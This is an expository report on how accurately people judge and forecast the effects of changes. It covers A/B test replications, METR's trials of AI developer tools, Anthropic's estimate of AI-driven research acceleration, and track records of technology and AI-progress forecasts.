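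Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, found this implausible because single changes rarely raise such metrics by more than 2% or 3%. Airbnb's search team, for example, ran 250 experiments over 18 months that together raised conversions by 6%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites in tests that ended in 2024 and 2025.

| Test | Size | Increase in clicks | p-value |
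|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG, a Norwegian DIY chain | 2.3 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs, a Norwegian hypermarket chain | 2.0 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |

The combined estimate, 0.21%, was too small to distinguish from zero even with seven million users. A prediction of "no effect" made in 2023 would have looked badly wrong against the published result but about right two years later.

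The original test was far too small. A standard formula for the number of users needed in each group is 16σ²/δ², where σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With 7.19% of visits leading to a click, σ² is 0.0719 × 0.9281, or about 0.067. A 2% lift is a difference of 0.0719 × 0.02, or about 0.0014, so detecting it takes about 516,000 users per group. In a test with fewer than 500, an estimate of such a small lift can reach significance only if it is hugely exaggerated. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true lift were 2%, a significant result from the original test would overstate it by a factor of about 28.

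The replications differed from the original study, which measured clicks on a "Contact Us" button on a start-up's now-defunct website. The Norwegian tests measured clicks on the add-to-basket button. Rounded corners may have had a larger effect on the first site, but it is implausible that the effect was a hundred times larger.

The replication also collected predictions, making it the closest equivalent in a journal to the guessing studies. Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025, *A/B Testing Throwdown*) invited practitioners to predict the combined lift before any results from the Norwegian sites were available. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten tests, the median prediction was 0.1% and the mean was 0.87%. The measured lift for the two sites was 0.56%.

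That is much more accurate than the guesses GoodUI collected, but the respondents had read in the invitation that the organizers suspected the published 55% was greatly exaggerated. They were also volunteers predicting the effect of a single change, and Kohavi and colleagues don't treat the poll as evidence about the true effect.

### What short tests miss

Even a large, careful test measures only what happens while it runs, often a week or two. A bug in one Bing experiment gave people very poor search results. Queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and found the ads relatively more useful. Bing's main goals included raising both, so the bug looked like a success by those measures. But people who keep getting poor results eventually switch to another search engine.

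To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The bug increased queries per session, which is a bad sign if it means people are struggling to find what they want. The recommended goal is more sessions per user, since satisfied people come back. The experiment can't show whether a change slowly attracts new users or puts them off, because its design fixes how many users see each version.

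A test can reveal downstream effects that nobody predicted, provided the company measures them. When Bing added extra links to its ads, revenue rose but measures of user experience got worse, probably because the ads took up more space. Bing then showed fewer ads per search. Kohavi reports that the final version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no overall harm to users.

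Other problems build up over many launches. Each new feature can interact with existing ones and needs maintenance for years, and in Kessler's model that burden doesn't fall on the team that launched it. A hundred features could each pass a two-week test but together make a product slower and more confusing, and none of those tests would have compared that product with a simpler one.

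## How well do people judge what a new tool does to their own work?

People can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work even after using it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, studied this with programmers in 2025. The programmers expected AI tools to make them faster and still believed this after finishing the work, although the tools had slowed them down. Their task ought to have been easier than that of the practitioners who guessed A/B test results, who were mostly judging changes to other people's websites.

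### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

The experiment had five steps.

1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and split up any that would take more than about two hours.
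2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, submitted it to the project for review as usual, and reported how long it had taken.
5. At the end of the study, the developer estimated how much AI had changed their completion times.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

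Becker and colleagues also described the experiment in detail to economists and machine-learning experts, who predicted the result and earned more if they were accurate.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
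| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards, they believed they had needed about 80. At the measured slowdown, the task would take 119 minutes.

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the slowdown, so its size is very uncertain. It is much clearer that the developers misjudged the effect, because even a 2% increase in task time would be 22 percentage points away from the 20% cut they believed in. The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025, used by experts on large and demanding projects, so it is a poor guide to what current tools do.

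The developers could predict reasonably well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks without AI, and 0.64 for tasks with it. But they got the direction of the tool's effect wrong, as the economists did with the lost wallets.

The outside experts were even further off. Earlier experiments had found large gains from AI on simpler work, and the experts may have expected those gains to carry over to experienced developers working on their own huge projects. In one experiment, developers using AI built a basic web server 56% faster, but Becker and colleagues point out that this was a small, artificial task that probably resembled much of the model's training data.

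### Why trying the tool did not correct the belief

Each developer completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, so they had recent experience of working both ways. They also knew how long each task had taken, because they reported the times used to measure the slowdown. But they could not observe how long an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI, so they could only compare different tasks. Task times vary so much that the confidence interval for the slowdown was 37 percentage points wide even with all 246 tasks.

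A developer comparing 15 tasks would therefore have learned little about the tool's effect. This would make individual estimates noisy, but it doesn't explain why the average estimate was so far off and so close to the original forecast. The developers may have kept their earlier opinion. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for saving time.

Asking people afterwards is not enough to establish ground truth, the record against which other answers are marked. Suppose an AI system had predicted that these tools would cut completion times by 20%. A company that checked the prediction by asking the developers at the end of the trial would have marked it exactly right, and would have marked a prediction of a 19% increase badly wrong.

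Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the developers overestimated how much AI was helping, so they kept using it when they were free to stop. Another was that they already knew their projects well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before. The AI tools also worked poorly on such large projects and lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge, for example that an odd-looking line of code had to stay so that older data would still work.

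The fifth explanation was that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up what it produced. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to test any of these explanations firmly.

The study found no clear evidence either way on whether developers took on more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but this could have been due to chance. If some of the extra time went into better or more thorough work, AI hurt productivity less than the 19% increase in time suggests, though the developers would still have been wrong about how long the work took.

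### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Estimated effect of AI on completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates point to a speedup, but their intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Among participants, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

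An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks, and AI would finish each of them in two hours. Eight would also take two hours each by hand, but the other two would take 20 hours each.

| Tasks submitted | Total time by hand | Total time with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 56 hours | 20 hours | −64% |
| Only the eight quick ones | 16 hours | 16 hours | 0% |

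If the developer submits only the eight quick tasks, the trial will show no benefit from a tool that would really save 36 hours.

The coin toss didn't solve the problem for the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something unrelated while an AI agent was running and then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.

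METR believes that developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are probably too low. This is plausible because the tools had improved. But METR based the belief partly on conversations with participants, and participants' impressions proved wrong in 2025. Developers who refuse to work without AI value it, but not necessarily because it saves them time. The developers in the 2025 trial kept using tools that slowed them down. Recruiting a control group also gets harder as more people come to depend on a tool.

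### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give anything up. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked about speed and value separately. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little value to the project.

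The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR worded the question. Two of the wordings should have produced about the same answer, but the results differed meaningfully.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 fell within the period of the original trial. Developers in that trial believed AI had cut their completion times by 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the 1.3 may be right for them. Still, respondents remembered a gain from a period when the only group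 METR had measured was slower with AI.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Surveys of AI's effect on productivity have tended to produce higher figures than field experiments. Better tools may explain part of the difference, because most of the experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both survey and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

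METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 result, or they may have overreacted to it. METR leans towards the first explanation but acknowledges that its staff may do work that AI helps with less.

The researchers also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. They could inspect the public work of two and were confident that both had overstated their gains. They doubted the claims of two more and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in the quantity of work than in its value.

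Respondents' answers were mostly consistent with each other, and METR removed only ten people for giving implausible ones. This is weak evidence that the answers were accurate, since someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled their output can still answer consistently. Respondents may also have been unusually enthusiastic about AI, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people using the tool, because they might be less biased about other people's work. Managers have a wider view, but they can't see how the work would have gone without the tool either.

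### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

Companies have to make similar judgements about themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects its AI progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

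In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

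In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". This time METR thought the company had understated the effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had seen a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

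The difference mattered because it bore on whether Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Since Anthropic's private estimate was so close to METR's, the understatement was largely in how the company summarized it for the public.

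Outsiders had also underestimated the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

#### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of its team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

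The public part of the evidence is a score that combines results from many AI benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

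These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, so they are much weaker evidence of AI's effect than a randomized trial would be. METR subjectively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August claim as one about how fast the work would go without AI. On that reading, Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been literally correct.

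Outsiders can't settle how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to accelerate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how large the speedup was. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

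#### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. The 12-fold figure measures something different from a doubling in the company's progress, so it isn't necessarily another wild overestimate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, shows how both figures could be roughly right.

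1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If growth in computing power has not sped up, the methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup came from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K). If the two are equally important, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × K). To double it with the same K, L must rise fourfold, and to triple it, ninefold.
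3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new one takes more work. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten times.

That is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match depends heavily on the second step, which assumes that labour counts for half of the result. If labour counted for two-thirds, that step would require an increase of only about three to five times. Even if the staff were right about their own speed, anyone who used their answer to measure the company's progress would overestimate that progress about sixfold.

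## How accurate are forecasts of new technologies and their social effects?

A forecast about a new technology may concern whether it will work, when it will arrive, how fast it will get cheaper and spread, or how it will affect society. People often combine these questions, as in "AI will soon replace radiologists", which is a claim about all four. Software might read scans as well as a doctor does, but arrive ten years later than predicted, be used in only a few hospitals, or be used in many hospitals that still hire radiologists.

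A technology's effects on society seem to be harder to predict than the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology. Expertise in the specific field made no difference, as DellaVigna and Vivalt also found for forecasts of social science experiments.

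### Whether and when a technology will work

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

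The panel judged about 45% of the forecasts correct. The figure was about 80% for computers and communication, and below about 50% for every other field. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Among the lowest rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's explanation for the gap between fields is that computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

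Military forecasts show a similar split. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 forecasts for about 2020 that were made in the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or fielded one experimentally. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for sensing, cyber warfare and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection.

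Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored a broader set of forecasts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. They came from 16 documents, looked at least ten years ahead, and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, Mullins's team could verify 435. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the verified forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for forecasts about technology and below 20% for those about the economy.

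| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Average grade of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A complete system exists by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |
| Mullins | 435 | Event happens within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |

The scoring rules probably account for much of the gap between the last two rows. Suppose an engineer in 1990 predicted a guided mortar shell for 2010, and an army fielded one in 2000. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the forecast would count as right because the shell existed by the deadline. Under Mullins's, it would count as wrong because the shell arrived before 2004. A research manager choosing what to fund may only need to know that the shell is feasible, but a general deciding when to stop buying older shells needs the date.

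Forecasts based on trends, models and scenarios succeeded 31–49% of the time, compared with the 21% expected from guessing. Expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time in the main test. Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, which overstates the accuracy of expert opinion. Mullins tested whether each method was significantly worse than guessing, and treated any method that wasn't as better.

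Forecasts from numerical trends also did significantly better than expert opinion. This is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. A better panel might have narrowed the gap.

Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But this analysis covers only the 236 forecasts whose events have a known date. Another 187 forecasts in the sample have no such date, and some of them predicted things that still haven't happened. Those forecasts were too early by an amount nobody can measure yet, so the full set probably tended to be too early.

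### What the hit rates leave out

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, found its results hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives vague wording as the first reason. The RAND report predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. It also predicted a central data store with "wide access", which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

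Whether a vague forecast counts as correct depends partly on who judges it. Albright's panellists differed greatly in how many of the 100 forecasts they accepted, and they disagreed most about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. When their assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. Another team following the same procedure might have produced a somewhat different average.

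A high hit rate may also mean that the questions were easy. Anyone could build a good record with predictions like "the world's population will stay above five billion." Perhaps most informed people in 1967 would have expected businesses to use computers everywhere by 2000, but nobody polled them, so we can't compare Kahn and Wiener's forecast with what others expected.

Forecasters rarely stated probabilities either, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive on time. Their second list supports this reading. It covers "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. The top of that range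 is 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were likelier still. If Muehlhauser is right, they were grossly overconfident, because only 45% arrived on time. However, Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so it is hard to treat 90–95% as a firm forecast.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge their study's most serious gap: they checked whether predicted technologies had appeared, but did not count those that appeared without being predicted. Their 0.76 is therefore close to a measure of precision, and they give no figure for recall. The Ericsson developers described earlier had perfect precision but missed two-thirds of the classes that changed. An army relying on an equally incomplete list would repeatedly face weapons it had not considered.

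### How fast technologies get cheaper and spread

Cost forecasts are easier to score than forecasts of inventions because we can compare the predicted number with the actual one. For costs, forecasters can also use very simple models, which assume that a cost falls by a fixed percentage each year or each time total production doubles. If solar panels get 20% cheaper with every doubling, a $100 panel will cost $41 after four doublings.

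In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared such models with experts' estimates of what energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models were more accurate overall, but both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

More recent forecasts erred in the opposite direction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 specialists and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

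| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The specialists' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high. One likely reason for the contrast with the earlier study is that solar and wind power had long records of falling costs, while air capture had hardly begun, so forecasters had to rely on plans and announcements.

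Individual forecasters in the tournament were no more accurate over the 38 questions than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's but still did not beat the trend rule. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Similarly, Bowen found that a forecast of "no effect" is hard to beat when most effects are small.

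### Two predictions about jobs

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was forecasting what software would be able to do by 2021 or 2026, but his advice made sense only if hospitals would then need far fewer doctors to read scans. He gave no figure for how many radiologists would lose their jobs.

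AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as missed, under the label "Radiologists obsolete". That grade is fair for his advice, since hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. But his forecast about software can't be scored without choosing the kinds of scan, the standard of accuracy and the radiologists to compare the software with, and he specified none of these.

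In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne produced a more careful estimate, which people have often misread. They estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning that computers could potentially do the work, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate.

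Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had not had large effects on employment by October 2026. As a forecast of jobs lost, Frey and Osborne's 47% would so far have been badly wrong. Their estimate is harder to fault because it concerns what machines could do, and because the two decades from 2013 do not end until 2033.

Frey and Osborne's estimate also relied on expert opinion, because there was no record of which occupations machines had taken over. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and a statistical model then extended those labels to 702 occupations. If the experts were wrong about what makes a job hard to automate, the model would have repeated their mistake in its estimates for the other occupations.

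### AI has mostly progressed faster than forecast

Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast AI performance on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
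|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so a good general record did not carry over to AI. The four errors are not independent, because if AI as a whole improves faster than people expect, their forecasts for every benchmark will be too low.

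People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Most of them were recruited through a newsletter and posts on X about AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Actual |
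|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

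The respondents came close on most of the benchmarks but were much further off on the consequences. They forecast half the revenue the companies earned and about three times the actual level of public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19 billion.

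Half a century after Wise's study, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same divide between technology and its effects in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed.

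Forecasts of AI progress for 2026 have also mostly been too slow. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored predictions by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would solve 23% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average, but the score had reached 53% a year before the deadline.

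Todd attributes these errors partly to AI progress speeding up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extending a trend works only if the forecaster picks the right trend, and formal models can go wrong in the same way. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, two well-known models of when human-level AI would arrive underestimated the growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

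#### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025, only one had been solved, by a human mathematician. Forecasters had several opportunities to predict when AI would solve another.

- In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers took part in a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. Todd reports a median answer of about 2054.
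- Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put a similar question to a panel of 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.
- Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.
- In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, according to Alexander.

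On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, coordinated by several mathematicians who did not contribute as experts in the subject. It also reports that AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the prize problems by early December.

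Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so this result alone can't prove that the summer forecast was unreasonable. But its Brier score was 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored, and it fits a long run of errors in the same direction. A 60% chance by 2040 is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Forecasters in 2026 gave a similar figure only months before the event, as if the past year's progress in AI had barely changed the odds.

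Specialists also underestimated AI progress. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in March 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a top journal, and had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. A few people expected rapid progress. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a correct prediction in July 2025 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

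The wording of the question matters here as much as it did for the forecasts of the 1960s. A 5% chance of AI *winning* a Millennium Prize in 2026 would still look like a sensible forecast, because nobody has collected the prize money and OpenAI has said it will not seek it.

### Forecasts of AI that were too fast

Some forecasters did overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a rapid rise to superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario put 12 months away would take about 18 months. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. Todd points out that it gave the leading AI company annualized revenue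 of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd judges that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger shows a worse record, with only one of the five predictions it had settled as of September 2026 coming true, the Olympiad gold medal. It was tracking 11 in total. The four that failed were Hinton's, Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

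Five predictions are far too few to calculate a hit rate, and the site deliberately picks the "loudest" ones. Keenable's longer list, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, includes only failures, so it can't provide a hit rate either. It is more useful for showing where failures cluster, including driverless cars, AI agents and job losses as well as superintelligence. Many of these predictions depend on employers, regulators or customers changing what they do, whereas a benchmark score depends only on the model.

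But AI adoption has sometimes outpaced forecasts. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, and Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most of the panel had expected 4%. Large changes in employment have so far taken longer to follow from AI use than the boldest predictions allowed. Moving every AI forecast earlier because of the benchmark record would have made the predictions about radiologists worse.

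## Why do people misjudge effects, and what reduces the error?

People overestimate some effects of changes and underestimate others. Behavioural scientists expected too much of nudges, planners expected too many railway passengers, and regulators overestimated the cost of their rules, but most forecasters underestimated progress in AI. Some promoters misstate their forecasts on purpose, but honest forecasters also make systematic errors. Psychologists, statisticians and economists have found causes for many of these errors. The cause matters because a correction that reduces one error can make another worse.

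### Planning from the details of one case

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished a forecaster's knowledge of the case at hand from knowledge of how similar cases turned out. An editor predicting a novel's sales knows its plot and author, and also roughly how many copies novels sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when those are scanty and unreliable.

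One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take despite a history of missed deadlines. A builder might think of ten things that could delay a house, such as a strike or a late delivery of bricks, and correctly give each a 7% chance. None seems worth planning for, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. Wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation, because people often underestimate even when it costs them money.

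Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students who were finishing their theses how long they would need. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. People in the paper's studies tended to be pessimistic about predictions in general but optimistic about the task in front of them.

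A similar habit may inflate forecasts of a policy's effect. One of the gym programmes described earlier told customers they were "gritty". Bowen suggests the practitioners thought about this message and overlooked the work schedules, moods and weather that also affect whether someone goes to the gym. Nobody has tested this on the gym forecasts, but it would explain why practitioners overestimated the effects of all 53 programmes.

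### Overlooked links

Kahneman later called this habit "what you see is all there is". A forecaster who concentrates on the obvious path from a change to its result leaves out the less obvious ones. This makes the forecast of an effect too large, and it can also make the forecast of scope too small.

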